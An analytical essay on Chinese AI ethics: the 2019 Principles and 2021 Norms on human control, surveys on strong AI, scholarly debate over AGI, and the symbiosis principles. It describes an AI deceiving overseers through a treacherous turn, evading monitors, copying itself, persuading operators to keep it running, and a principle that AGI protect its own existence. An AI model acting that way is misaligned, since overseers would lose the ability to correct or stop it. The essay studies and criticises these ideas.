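Stopping a system is a different kind of power because it affects everyone who depends on the system. A passenger can get out of a self-driving taxi, but presumably shouldn't be able to shut down the whole fleet. The committee gave the right to "humans" without specifying whether that means the user, the operator or the state. Operators and authorities would probably do the stopping, since the norm on emergencies requires suppliers to help "relevant parties" intervene. CSET translates the right as one to "terminate" systems, but the Chinese verb, *zhongzhi*, usually means to suspend something that may later resume,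 so the committee may have been thinking more of pausing systems than of permanently removing them.

The right to stop a system also doesn't guarantee that anyone can. A superintelligence might copy itself elsewhere or persuade its operators to leave it running. The committee named no technical means of keeping control, such as tests that a model must pass before release. Still, if "always" is taken literally, the requirement that AI always stay under human control, together with researchers' duty to refuse work that violates ethics, implies that nobody should build a system people could not control. The committee didn't draw that conclusion and may not have intended it. Supporters of permanent human control can nonetheless cite the Norms as an official Chinese text that supports their view, which they can't do with the Long-term Planning principle because its test is whether AI is beneficial.

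The strongest objection to the rule is that AI that reacts faster than people, such as software that balances a power grid, may be safer without constant human intervention. An operator who panics and stops the software could cause a blackout. One possible answer is that the Norms give people the right to stop a system but do not require them to supervise every decision. However, the committee gave no guidance on when stopping a system would be more dangerous than letting it run.

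### From principles to norms

Much of the content of the Principles carries over into the Norms. The table shows the main changes, based on the Chinese texts.

| Subject | Principles, 2019 | Norms, 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Keep improving controllability | AI always under human control, with rights to refuse, withdraw and stop | Firmer |
| Responsibility | Shared by developers, users and others | Humans bear final responsibility | Firmer |
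| Theft and leaks of personal data | "Oppose" | "Must not" | Firmer |
| Officials' powers | No provision | Define their limits and prevent abuse | Added |
| Emergencies | No provision | Response plans and compensation | Added |
| Bias | Eliminate it | Avoid it and strive for non-discrimination | Softer |
| More advanced AI | Research and foresight on its risks | Only the risks of AI development in general | Dropped |
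| Regional gaps | Narrow them | No provision | Dropped |

Surprisingly, the committee left the passage on more advanced AI out of the 2021 Norms, even though it strengthened the rule on control. Members probably saw no need to repeat the passage, since the Norms implement the Principles and don't replace them. Most of the 2021 text also deals with what officials, companies and users should do in their daily work, so a research agenda for future AI would have been out of place. It is possible, but less likely, that members had lost interest in the subject.

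Even so, the committee changed its test for future AI from benefit to humanity in 2019 to human control in 2021. The earlier test was much like the one in the Beijing AI Principles.

### Harmony, people and the word *anquan*

Both texts contain expressions that sound vague in English but have a history in Chinese philosophy or politics. The best known is harmony. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, connects the committee's "human-computer harmony and friendliness" with a saying in the *Analects* of Confucius that the noble person harmonizes with others without conforming to them, while the mean person conforms without harmonizing. She draws on the philosopher Li Chenyang, who describes harmony as a continuing process in which different parties balance their conflicts through creative tension and change one another.

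The committee asked for more one-sided change. In its texts, AI conforms to human values and stays under human control, and nothing suggests that humans should change their values to suit AI. By the standard of the *Analects*, that is closer to conformity. Li's idea of mutual change would suit a proposal that humans and advanced AI adapt to each other, which the committee did not make.

Confucian language also reached the committee through the Communist Party. Fung and Etienne note that the May Fourth Movement of 1919 rejected Confucian values in favour of science and democracy. Chinese leaders revived the idea of a harmonious society much later. Di Toro dates Hu Jintao's promotion of it to 2004 and adds that Xi Jinping uses the word less often. To a Chinese official in 2019, "harmony" was therefore a recent political slogan as well as an ancient ideal, so its presence in the Principles doesn't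 prove that the drafters were thinking of Confucius.

"People-centred" has a similar double origin. The Chinese phrase, *yi ren wei ben*, means taking people as the root. Di Toro associates it with Confucian thought, while Hu made it the core of his Scientific Outlook on Development, the Party doctrine of the 2000s. Hu's doctrine contrasted it with pursuing growth regardless of the harm it caused, whereas in AI ethics the contrast is with machines. The phrase was absent from the 2019 Principles. The committee added it in 2021, along with other political expressions such as increasing people's "sense of gain". The third of the 2019 principles, on green, coordinated, inclusive and shared development, likewise follows a list of development goals that the Party adopted in 2015. Both texts also refer to a community of common destiny for humanity, Xi's formula for China's foreign policy. *Ethical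 Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), a journal article co-written by committee member Huang Tiejun, uses a version of this formula in presenting AI as an opportunity to build such a community.

Di Toro considers the Chinese documents less human-centred than Europe's. The European Union's guidelines give human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy", and she finds no such claim in a position paper that China's foreign ministry published in 2022. The contrast is fair for that paper, but less so for the 2021 Norms. The committee made no claim about the moral status of humans, but it gave them permanent control and final responsibility, which amounts to primacy in practice.

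According to Di Toro, the "self-reflection and self-discipline" that the Norms require at every stage of a system's life also comes from Confucian ethics. The requirement is practical too, because the committee has no power to punish anyone and must rely on developers to restrain themselves. The Confucian tradition gives it respectable language for asking them to do so.

The most troublesome term for English readers is *anquan*, which means both safety and security. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and security means protection from attackers. New America keeps both meanings by translating the heading of the fifth principle as "Secure/safe and controllable", but the English version in China Daily has only "Safety and Controllability". The China Daily version also requires AI to ensure "social security" in the first principle, which English readers will take to mean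 pensions. The Norms use *anquan* three times in a single clause, which prohibits uses of AI that endanger national security, public security and safety at work.

A search for "AI safety" in translated Chinese documents will turn up passages about hackers, street crime and factory accidents, so counting them would exaggerate official interest in loss of control. The term "controllable" was ambiguous in the 2017 plan but is clearer in the 2021 Norms, where the committee specified human control over AI.

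Both English versions of the first principle include the phrase "human rights", but the 2019 Chinese text uses a broader expression, the "rights and interests" of humanity. The standard Chinese term for human rights appears only in the 2021 text.

### The comparison with Europe

The European guidelines of 2019 make a good comparison because they have a similar origin. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) reports that the European Commission set up an independent expert group in June 2018 and that the group delivered the guidelines nine months later. They contain seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

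Fung and Etienne compared European AI ethics principles with the Chinese Principles of 2019 and found different kinds of demands under similar headings. In their reading, the Europeans set conditions that AI must meet, while the Chinese committee describes an ideal to work towards. Their main example is discrimination. European AI "must be fair", whereas Chinese developers should "eliminate prejudices and discriminations as much as possible". Similarly, Europe requires transparency, while China wants to "continuously improve" it. They trace the European approach to the Enlightenment and the experience of totalitarianism, and the Chinese one to the Confucian idea of a virtuous government that guides society.

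Fung and Etienne's example about discrimination depends on a translation. "As much as possible" appears in the China Daily version, but the Chinese text has only "eliminate", and New America translates it that way. Taken literally, the Chinese demand is stricter than the European one, since no developer can remove every bias. Their example about transparency still holds, because the Chinese text does include continuous improvement. Their argument about discrimination fits the 2021 Norms better than the text they analysed, since the committee by then asked developers only to "strive" for non-discrimination.

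"Must" is also weaker in the European text than it seems. PANELFIT's *Fairness, diversity and non-discrimination* quotes a passage that begins "In order to achieve Trustworthy AI, we must enable inclusion and diversity". The passage states what a developer has to do to earn the label "trustworthy", and the guidelines it comes from were voluntary.

### Trust in the state, or common ground

Fung and Etienne argue from this comparison that the Chinese principles are based on the assumption that citizens trust the state to protect them from companies and criminals, while the European ones also protect citizens from the state. Their clearest example is privacy, which both texts defend, though in China the state keeps full access to personal data. As evidence of trust, they cite a 2018 Ipsos survey in which about 70 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, and a study in which Chinese participants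 accepted AI more readily, and feared it less, than Germans and Britons did.

These surveys measure attitudes to AI, which may differ from attitudes to the government, and people may hesitate to criticise either to a pollster. The surveys also provide little evidence of what the drafters assumed, and the 2019 text provides better evidence. Its privacy principle covers theft, leaks and other illegal collection of data, so it does not apply to lawful surveillance.

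The 2021 Norms, published after Fung and Etienne wrote, complicate the argument. The norm on official powers requires managers of AI to respect privacy, freedom and dignity, and not to harm individuals through improper use of power. This suggests that the committee did not simply trust the state, but it gave citizens no means to enforce the norm. Users may report problems to the "relevant parties", but they have no right to contest a decision. The European guidelines, by contrast, call for people to be able to challenge decisions by AI systems and by "the humans operating them".

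A related reading is that Chinese AI ethics serves social stability, though the support for this comes mainly from documents other than the governance committee's. According to the summary in CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), the Party and government's 2021 draft on science ethics called for review of research that could endanger social stability. In its introduction to the draft of the later AI ethics measures, CSET describes one purpose of review as preventing technology from undermining the "Communist Party-led social order". The committee's own texts mention neither the Party nor stability, but they make "societal security" a premise of AI development and forbid harm to national security and the public interest. An official could use any of these phrases to suppress an AI product that spread unwelcome opinions.

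There is also a good case that the Chinese texts mostly overlap with those of other countries. Fung and Etienne cite two reviews of AI principles, one of 84 documents and one of 36, that found broad convergence. They warn that the same word can have different meanings, but stress that engineers in China, Europe and the United States learn from a common curriculum and work to the same international standards. They recommend that countries adopt the Chinese and European guidelines together.

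The case for overlap between China and Europe is strongest for technical demands. A test of whether a system withstands damaged inputs works the same way in Beijing and Brussels. The 2021 Norms also brought China closer to Europe on human control, since the 2019 Principles had nothing as specific as the European requirement of human agency and oversight. The case is weakest on which humans are in charge. In both places, people should be able to stop an AI system. But Europeans should also have a way to challenge how an authority uses one, and the Chinese committee provided none. That difference would matter more as systems became more capable, because whoever controlled a superintelligence would hold great power over everyone else, even if the system obeyed perfectly.

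## The 2021 survey on strong AI, and the dispute over whether to build it

In the summer of 2021, shortly before the national governance committee published its Norms, Zeng Yi and his colleague Sun Kang asked people in China whether humans could build strong AI, meaning AGI and superintelligence, and whether they should. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* reported the results in 2023, when AGI and superintelligence were much more familiar subjects.

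The researchers posted 13 questions online from 18 May to 14 July 2021 and shared the link in their feeds and groups of friends on WeChat, China's main messaging app. They also recruited 63 experts with academic honours, such as fellowships, through BAAI and three professional associations for computing, AI and automation. After discarding 17 invalid forms, they had 1,032 responses. About 29 per cent of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, 27 per cent worked in other natural sciences, and 5 per cent were scholars in the humanities and social sciences. The other 38 per cent had other occupations.

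The table gives the main results. An existential risk here means a danger to humanity's survival. Two of the figures for all respondents appear in both orders because Zeng and Sun give them in one order in one passage and reverse them in another.

| View | All respondents | Respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should develop strong AI | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% |
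| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with it | 68.51% or 68.99% | 75.81% |
| It can coexist harmoniously with humans | 68.99% or 68.51% | 69.35% |

Most respondents also thought that strong AI was possible, including just over 76 per cent of those in AI and 80.65 per cent of those with honours. The benefit they mentioned most often was higher productivity. When they described the risks in their own words, the most common worry was that people would not be able to control such a system. Many also feared unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor.

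The respondents with honours gave more detailed reasons. Some feared that strong AI would become self-aware, compete with humans for resources or attack people who did not share its ideology. Others hoped it would prevent natural disasters and help humans explore the universe. They did not expect strong AI soon. When asked for the highest animal level that autonomous AI could reach by 2030, 21 per cent chose the fruit fly, 16 per cent the rat and fewer than 5 per cent (three people) the human.

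The survey gives only weak support to Zeng and Sun's description of this group as more optimistic than average. Most of the differences between the two columns amount to one or two people, and the largest, on humans' willingness to coexist, amounts to about four. The group was also slightly more worried than average about existential risk. The percentages are consistent with 61 or 62 answers, so one or two of the 63 people apparently skipped questions.

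### Three majorities

It is tempting to conclude that most respondents wanted strong AI, thought it might end humanity and expected to live with it in harmony. Each view had a majority, but these may have been different majorities. Zeng and Sun give separate totals, which correspond to 796 people in favour of development, 706 who saw an existential risk and at least 707 who expected harmony from either side. The smallest possible overlap between the first two groups is

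796 + 706 − 1,032 = 470 people, or 45.5 per cent.

Adding the third group gives

470 + 707 − 1,032 = 145 people, or 14 per cent.

At most 68 per cent of respondents could have held all three views. If the answers were unrelated, the share would be about 36 per cent. The survey therefore shows that at least a large minority wanted to build something they considered an existential risk, but not that most respondents held all three views.

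A person can agree with all three statements without contradiction, partly because of their wording. Saying that strong AI "poses" a risk leaves open how large the risk is, and "can" coexist with humans means only that harmony is possible. Someone could agree with all three whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a million or one in five. Most respondents also thought strong AI was more than ten years away, which would leave time to make it safer. Some said that harmony would depend mainly on how humans behaved.

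In *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019), an essay on humanism in the age of AI, the Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa accepts that superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even destroy humans. He nevertheless rejects defeatism, because he thinks people increase their own intellectual powers by inventing and improving AI, and must now consciously advance their own evolution. His optimism requires human abilities to grow fast enough to keep up, which is far from certain, because inventing a machine doesn't give its inventor the machine's abilities.

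Zeng and Sun concluded that preventing the development of strong AI would go against the majority's view, and that researchers should prepare for its risks before it arrives. Preparing early is sound even if strong AI is unlikely, since nobody can guarantee that a solution will be ready in time. Majority support shows a government what people want, but has no bearing on whether building strong AI is safe. It's also unclear how many of the 77 per cent would still want strong AI if it came with a particular chance of extinction. Zeng later gave his own answer to the risk in his principles on symbiosis with living AI.

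### How far to trust the numbers

The respondents were a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could easily reach. Friends of AI researchers, and friends of those friends, probably know more about AI than the average Chinese adult and may like it more. Zeng and Sun say they surveyed mainly young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields, but the largest group in their breakdown was "other professions", which may include some students. The figures are a poor estimate of Chinese opinion.

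The results for small subgroups are even less reliable. Support for developing strong AI was lowest in the humanities and social sciences, at 63.64 per cent, which Zeng and Sun took as a sign of greater concern about ethics and safety. But the group had only 55 people, of whom 35 said yes, and seven more yes answers would have raised its support to the same level as everyone else's.

The swapped coexistence figures barely affect the overall result, because they differ by only five people. But the mistake shows that nobody checked the text carefully, and readers cannot tell whether respondents trusted humans or strong AI slightly more.

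The figure on timing has caused more confusion. Zeng and Sun report that 89.08 per cent chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. That covers everyone who picked any date, so it mainly shows that about 11 per cent did not. The most popular choice was 2050, with "after 2120" second. But in their summary Zeng and Sun write that around 90 per cent found the period after 2120 "even more promising", and they compare the figure with foreign forecasts for 2109 and 2118, although "after 2120" is not a specific date. In *Survey*, a study of Chinese students, Corvino and Li (2024) then wrongly reported that around 90 per cent believed strong AI would appear only after 2120.

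Among AI scholars and developers, 87.88 per cent chose a date, although only a little over 76 per cent had said that strong AI was achievable. Some may have chosen "after 2120" to mean never.

Zeng's own opinions are another possible source of bias. Harmony is his favourite theme, and the survey asked about "harmonious" coexistence. He has also publicly expressed worry about extinction. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he has signed a statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. However, the survey's results did not support a halt, even if he had wanted them to.

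### The students and the pause poll

The same is true of a second poll by Zeng's Center for Long-term AI, about the pause letter of March 2023. Corvino and Li report that 27.4 per cent of the Chinese respondents supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65 per cent supported a six-month pause in all research on large AI models. But 90.81 per cent wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in services to society.

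These answers are easy to reconcile, because a pause stops development for everyone, whereas a mandatory framework lets it continue and places the burden on the companies. The question also didn't specify what the framework would contain, so both people who wanted a short privacy checklist and people who wanted regulators to ban models that escape human control could agree. The 91 per cent figure is good evidence that respondents did not want companies to regulate themselves, but it doesn't show much about which rules they would accept.

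Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities in April 2024. They recruited them on message boards open only to current students and paid each a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan. They report 510 students from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking in the summary, but reverse the figures in the method section. Eighty per cent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85.3 per cent wanted the government to regulate it. Fewer students supported a six-month worldwide pause (35.16 per cent) than opposed it (43.29 per cent).

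The students ranked misaligned AI last among the possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Only 17.32 per cent were worried that AI could threaten the human race, while 63.71 per cent were not. In Zeng and Sun's survey, 68.41 per cent saw an existential risk.

The difference in wording probably explains much of this gap. Zeng and Sun asked about the risk from strong AI, so respondents could say yes even if they thought nobody would ever build it. Corvino and Li asked how worried people were about machines with AI, and only half of their students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans. But even if all the worried students were in that half, they would make up only about 35 per cent of it, so something else must have contributed to the gap.

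One possibility is that people who admit a risk often don't worry much about it. The difference between the samples may also matter, because Zeng and Sun reached people through an AI ethics researcher's contacts, who may have already heard the arguments about extinction. Three years of rapid progress also separated the surveys, but it's hard to say how that would affect the answers, since chatbots made powerful AI seem closer and also made it part of ordinary student life.

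The ranking question compared AI with other causes of extinction, so a student could consider AI quite dangerous and still put nuclear war first. AI came last in that ranking, but when Corvino and Li asked which risks from AI itself were most concerning, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Quoting only the last-place result would therefore make the students seem less concerned than they were.

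Adults in the United States also ranked AI last when the American research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. The evidence of a national difference is better on the pause, which 51 per cent of Americans supported in a poll by the same group. But that poll was taken a year earlier, soon after the open letter, and it covered adults in general.

Fear of the authorities might have affected the students' answers on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, as Corvino and Li acknowledge, especially since respondents had to give a WeChat ID to be paid. Fear is a less likely explanation for their calm about extinction, because China's government has no obvious reason to punish a student for worrying about future AI.

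### Should researchers stay away from strong AI?

Chinese computer scientists had already argued about strong AI in print in 2018. Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, published his views in the magazine of the China Computer Federation, and Huang Tiejun replied in the next issue. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) summarises both positions. In its summary, Zhou argues that progress comes from narrow AI, which handles particular tasks, that mainstream researchers do not regard AGI as their goal, and that they should not actively pursue it because of various concerns. Huang argues that humanity cannot remain satisfied with weak AI, that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence, and that great scientific questions such as consciousness remain open.

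Huang, Zhou's opponent, helped to write this summary of Zhou's views. He and the computer scientist Gao Wen were among the seven researchers who wrote the 2021 paper. As head of BAAI, Huang also took part in the early discussions about Zeng's survey and helped to contact the organisations through which the experts were recruited.

Zhou's case combines a factual claim and an ethical one. The factual claim was fairly accurate in 2018, but general-purpose language models have since weakened it. The ethical claim doesn't depend on the factual one. If strong AI is dangerous and narrow AI can provide most of the benefits, researchers have good reason to stop at narrow AI, particularly if strong AI is within reach.

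Huang replies that nobody can halt the process. Even if that prediction is right, it doesn't justify taking part, just as knowing that burglary will continue doesn't justify committing it. The prediction does raise a practical problem for Zhou, because careful researchers who abstained might leave the work to careless ones. Abstention would then make strong AI safer only if it were widespread, and Zhou would need a way to bring that about.

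Liu and colleagues side with Huang in that they plan for AGI, but their account of the dangers is grim. They trace the risks to three sources: people can't interpret the models, algorithms and hardware may fail, and a conscious AGI might make its own decisions. Their concept of AGI includes consciousness, unlike Zeng and Sun's, though both use the same Chinese term. They also expect an AGI to be able to redesign itself, with each improvement speeding up the next, until it is far beyond human understanding.

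Liu and colleagues borrow the idea of a "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a weak AI obeys because people can control it but may stop obeying once it surpasses them. They compare people and AI to an employer and an agent whose interests differ. An AGI could adapt its behaviour to its situation, so passing early tests would not show that it would be reliable later.

The paper first recommends that researchers look for mathematical explanations of how deep learning works, agree on standards for models and data, and restrict what an AGI may do. The restrictions would involve two networks, one holding the system's underlying values and the other selecting its actions. Because nobody can easily read values inside a network, programmers would add explicit rules to the second one. Trusted computing, which the paper likens to an immune system for computers, would monitor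 the AGI over time and interrupt any action that departs from acceptable values.

For systems in use, Liu and colleagues review four of Bostrom's ways to choose an AI's motives. Developers could state rules or goals directly, limit the system's ambitions, start with a system whose motives are acceptable and make it more intelligent, or give it a procedure for working out the right standards. Each has problems. For example, a system whose goal is to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy, and good motives might not survive a large increase in intelligence. They also suggest teaching an AGI human values through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, or through evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep those that score best.

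The two halves of the paper are hard to reconcile. If an AGI can deceive people by behaving well during tests, it can also behave well while being monitored. Monitoring would help only if it could stop a harmful action quickly or reveal something about the system's reasoning. Liu and colleagues also want AGI to "learn to learn" and develop something like human consciousness, but conclude that it should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. They may mean that people should decide when it learns, but that would be difficult to control in a system they expect to improve itself.

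They say that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would end in catastrophe by default, and they recommend designing a controlled one. This gives Zhou a better argument than the one they attribute to him, because every measure in the paper requires a solution to the problem of deceptive AI, while choosing not to build strong AI does not. They also found that Chinese researchers and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to the safety of AGI, which makes it doubtful that the safety problems would be solved before strong AI was built.

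### Near worries and distant ones

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, dismisses neither the near-term nor the long-term dangers of AI. In a long essay that Ding introduces in *The Bostrom of China?*, Zhao lists four near-term worries: the dilemmas of self-driving cars, unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. He places superintelligence in the long term and considers it an existential risk.

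Zhao proposes three conditions for safety. Humanity would need practically unlimited energy, for instance from very efficient solar power, so that humans and superintelligence did not compete for it. Engineers would need to build in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming. And the world would need a new politics based on his theory of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea of the whole world as a single political community.

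Abundant energy would remove one motive for conflict, though a superintelligence might also want land and materials, or want to prevent people from switching it off. The bomb is a clearer safeguard than most because it is tied to a particular event. However, an AI that learns is always changing, so engineers would have to decide which changes should set off the bomb. They would also have to stop the system from disabling the device or having someone else build an altered copy. The political condition addresses the difficulty Zhou raises about abstention, since a single world order could stop every laboratory at once. But it seems less likely than the other two to arrive in time, and a world authority that controlled superintelligence could become a danger. Zhao went on to publish a book on AI in 2022, which Zhou Xuejian reviewed in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang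 Zhao*.

Other scholars focus first on society. Yuan, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, argues from Marx's theory of history that the benefits and risks of AI both come from how people apply it. How they apply it depends on the mode of production, meaning who owns what and for whose benefit people work. The same software might shorten everyone's working day in one economy and put half the staff out of work in another. On this view, the question of whether AI will rule humanity distracts from the question of who uses AI to hold power today.

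Yuan's argument works well for tools but less well for the AI that Liu and colleagues fear, which would deceive its operators under any economic system. Yuan could answer that people would still have chosen to build it, perhaps because of competition. That is a fair point about the cause, but a change of ownership would not make an existing AI controllable.

Wang and Zhang, in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*, start from the principle that people ought not to do everything science makes possible, which Zhou could share. Their concerns are closer to everyday life than Zhou's. They want people to remain useful and keep their natural instincts, and to prevent a technological divide from making society less fair. They also fear that culture will weaken if people pass it on in an oversimplified form. They recommend assessing projects in advance and pausing periodically to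 reconsider them, a procedure that could also apply to strong AI if the reviewers were free to reject projects.

Chen Yun is similarly impatient with extremes in *AI 时代的数智治理*, a 2025 article on how to govern AI. Chen contrasts accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, with supporters of superalignment. Chen proposes a humanist programme of changes to education and more international cooperation, and calls for a new Renaissance to replace stories of utopia and doomsday. The harms Chen names include lost jobs and "technofeudalism", in which technology companies hold power like feudal lords.

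*中國人工智能立法* (2026), a legal essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns that "risk anxiety" could distort China's planned AI law. It criticizes people for mixing discrimination, privacy and unemployment with AI's eventual domination of humans, as if all would happen at once, and then demanding strict regulation of everything. Separating the risks is sensible, but a later danger may need preparation now, and rules designed around present products may not provide it.

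Putting present harms first is easiest to defend where money and officials' time are limited, because the victims of unfair software already exist and regulators can see whether a remedy works. The argument for ignoring strong AI is weaker, because much of the work helps with both. Better ways to interpret a model, for example, would help officials look for discrimination as well as deception.

### The Fudan report of 2026

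By June 2026 some Chinese ethicists were writing as if superintelligence were close. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report for that year's World AI Conference, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe superintelligence as moving from imagination to a real-world problem. They think the current approach to AI ethics, which increasingly relies on law, institutions and engineering, will not be enough.

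They reject three common assumptions: that narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence are stages of one continuous development, that AI systems can be ranked by level, and that AI is basically a tool. The lead writer, Yang Qingfeng, had criticized the first assumption in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), where he compared AI's development to a rock that has cracked but not quite split. In his account, AI changes from a tool into an agent, then into a subject with its own knowledge, and finally alters the conditions of human existence.

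The Fudan writers call the resulting danger "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described human life as taking place inside shared spheres. Ordinary risk assessment treats a hazard as separate from the people it threatens, as when a factory lists its dangerous machines and puts a fence around each. The Fudan writers believe that superintelligence would surround people and change how they live, so nobody could stand outside it to fence it off. The idea describes a kind of gradual dependence that a test of a single model would miss, but it is much less helpful to an engineer deciding whether to release that model, because it sets no threshold.

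As a remedy, they propose a positive contract between humans and AI. They distinguish it from a negative contract, which parties accept out of weakness or fear and which a state may abandon once it is strong enough. The positive contract would develop over time, and they describe a shift from one-way alignment to two-way "co-contracting". An "Ethicist AI" would put the contract into practice.

Under the Fudan proposal, software would monitor ethical friction between people and machines as it occurred. It would use a logic with four values instead of the ordinary two, true and false. Four-valued systems usually add "both" and "neither", which lets a computer record a conflict without settling it. For example, a patient might tell a care robot to keep a diagnosis secret when the hospital's rules require it to inform the family. The robot could mark disclosure as both required and forbidden,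 take no action for the moment, and ask a person to make the final decision.

This arrangement would suit a care robot that waits when told to. With a superintelligence, it depends on the system's willingness to suspend its own action and accept the answer, so it assumes much of the control it is supposed to provide. The Fudan writers see that a strong party can leave a negative contract, but a superintelligence would be the strongest party, and calling the contract positive doesn't give it a reason to stay.

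They also leave the status of the two parties uncertain. If humans always have the last word, the AI is closer to an employee than an equal partner, and the term "co-contracting" implies more equality than the mechanism provides. But if the AI can refuse, human control is no longer guaranteed.

Wang and Ma, two philosophers at Xiamen University, reach a similarly hopeful conclusion using evolutionary theory and game theory. *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* argues that humans and AI could form a harmonious society that benefits both. It also argues that AI could in principle be conscious, because the same mental functions might exist in different materials. Game theorists often explain lasting cooperation by each side's ability to reward or punish the other later. Humans could do that with an AI of roughly their own abilities, but they might have nothing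 to offer a superintelligence and no way to punish it. Harmony would then depend on the superintelligence caring about humans for some other reason.

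## The Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI

Zeng Yi and two colleagues at his Center for Long-term AI, Lu Enmeng and Sun Kang, had already suggested such a reason in January 2023, namely that a superintelligence would probably have more empathy than humans do. Their *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, which also appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics*, sets out rules for a society that includes superintelligence. The document comes from a research centre and has no legal force. They describe it as preparation for the future and expect to revise it as new kinds of life appear. Unlike the 2021 Norms, which Zeng also contributed to and which place duties only on people, the *Principles* gives duties to AI systems as well and includes duties that people have towards them.

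### Nine forms of life

The Principles predict that technology will create intelligent life that matches or exceeds humans, displacing them from the top of the "intelligence pyramid". People might use brain-computer interfaces to become humans with augmented intelligence, or copy their minds into a computer to create digital humans. Engineers might also build AGI and superintelligence. With ordinary humans, that makes five forms of intelligent life, which the Principles call the "human-based" core of the society. Animals, plants, artificial animals and artificial plants bring the total to nine, and the Principles allow for others.

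The Principles class today's AI as machine intelligence, an inanimate tool that serves the nine living members and is not one of them. They state that AGI and superintelligence "have life", but offer no test for telling when a machine has come alive. The reason seems to be consciousness, which the drafters think must be created artificially before AI can match human intelligence in every respect. But consciousness can't be their general criterion for life, because the nine members include plants. Biologists usually look for features such as metabolism and reproduction, which a conscious program on a server might lack.

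The missing test matters because how people may treat a system depends on the label. A company could call its model alive to protect it from inspectors, or call it a tool to avoid owing it anything. Zeng has since drawn the line differently, telling a People's Daily commentator in *Superintelligence development* (2026) that AGI is an information-processing tool and only superintelligence is "life-like". He may have been reporting common usage, but under that definition AGI would no longer be among the nine.

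Two of Zeng's institutes apply a much stricter rule to present technology. Their draft *Ethical Principles and Guidelines for Digital Technology*, which covers AI, would keep digital technology under meaningful human control "at all times and under any circumstances". The two texts are compatible if control applies to tools and symbiosis to living AI. A system would then move from one set of rules to the other when it came alive, but neither text has a procedure for deciding whether that has happened.

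### The three lists

The *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* contain eleven principles for AGI and superintelligence. Under these principles, developers should model the systems on natural intelligence, make them conscious in stages, give them emotions to communicate with, and raise their empathy and altruism to the human level or above. The systems should not harm humans or stand by while humans come to harm. They should respect privacy, correct their own misunderstandings of people, follow human morality as far as possible, and comply with the law. They should also help humans become augmented or digital if humans explicitly need this, and protect their own existence.

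Some of these principles resemble Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. His robots may not harm a person or allow harm through inaction, must obey human orders, and must protect themselves where that doesn't conflict with the other two laws. Zeng and his colleagues include close versions of the rules on harm and self-protection, but no general duty to obey people. Their AGI must comply with laws, which is a much weaker requirement than obeying whoever operates it.

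Six of the principles apply to humans. They should respect all life, including artificial life, and should not do to other beings what they would not want those beings to do to them. They should also respect the privacy of AI and avoid prejudice against other higher intelligences. As creators, they are responsible for checking and verifying the beings they build. They also need to write new laws, because traditional ones were made for humans alone.

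Five more principles apply to everyone. Humans and AI should respect each other's values and autonomy, and neither should fool or discriminate against a being because of its level of intelligence. They should cooperate, settle conflicts through empathy, and build trust, with the more intelligent side working to make communication possible. They should also protect the natural environment together.

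Two clauses in these lists could cause serious trouble. One says that all the intelligent members should take part in writing the society's laws, but a digital human or an AGI could presumably copy itself many times before a vote, and the Principles offer no way of counting the copies. The other calls for AGI and superintelligence to regulate life forms that cannot understand morality. This probably means animals, but a superintelligence with a moral theory too complicated for people to follow might decide that the clause also covered humans.

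### Consciousness, privacy and survival

Liu and colleagues had counted the independent decisions of a conscious AGI among the main dangers. The symbiosis principles treat consciousness as a safeguard, arguing that a system with real understanding can make safer decisions. This is plausible for accidents, since a care robot that knows what pain is might handle a patient more gently. But understanding pain doesn't prevent deliberate harm, since a torturer understands it too. Consciousness would also create a moral problem, because it might give a system an interest in continuing to exist. By 2026 Zeng was linking consciousness to danger. He said that a superintelligence would have autonomous consciousness and that humans would likely be unable to understand many of its thoughts, which would make it less controllable.

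The Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI require people to respect an AI's privacy as long as it poses no "actual challenge to human safety". In return, the AI must explain itself where its private affairs concern humans. Private information would presumably include a system's internal states, which safety researchers examine to find out whether a model is deceiving them. If they had to demonstrate a danger before looking, they could never begin. Allowing inspection on reasonable suspicion, as courts do when they issue search warrants, would fix this without abolishing AI privacy.

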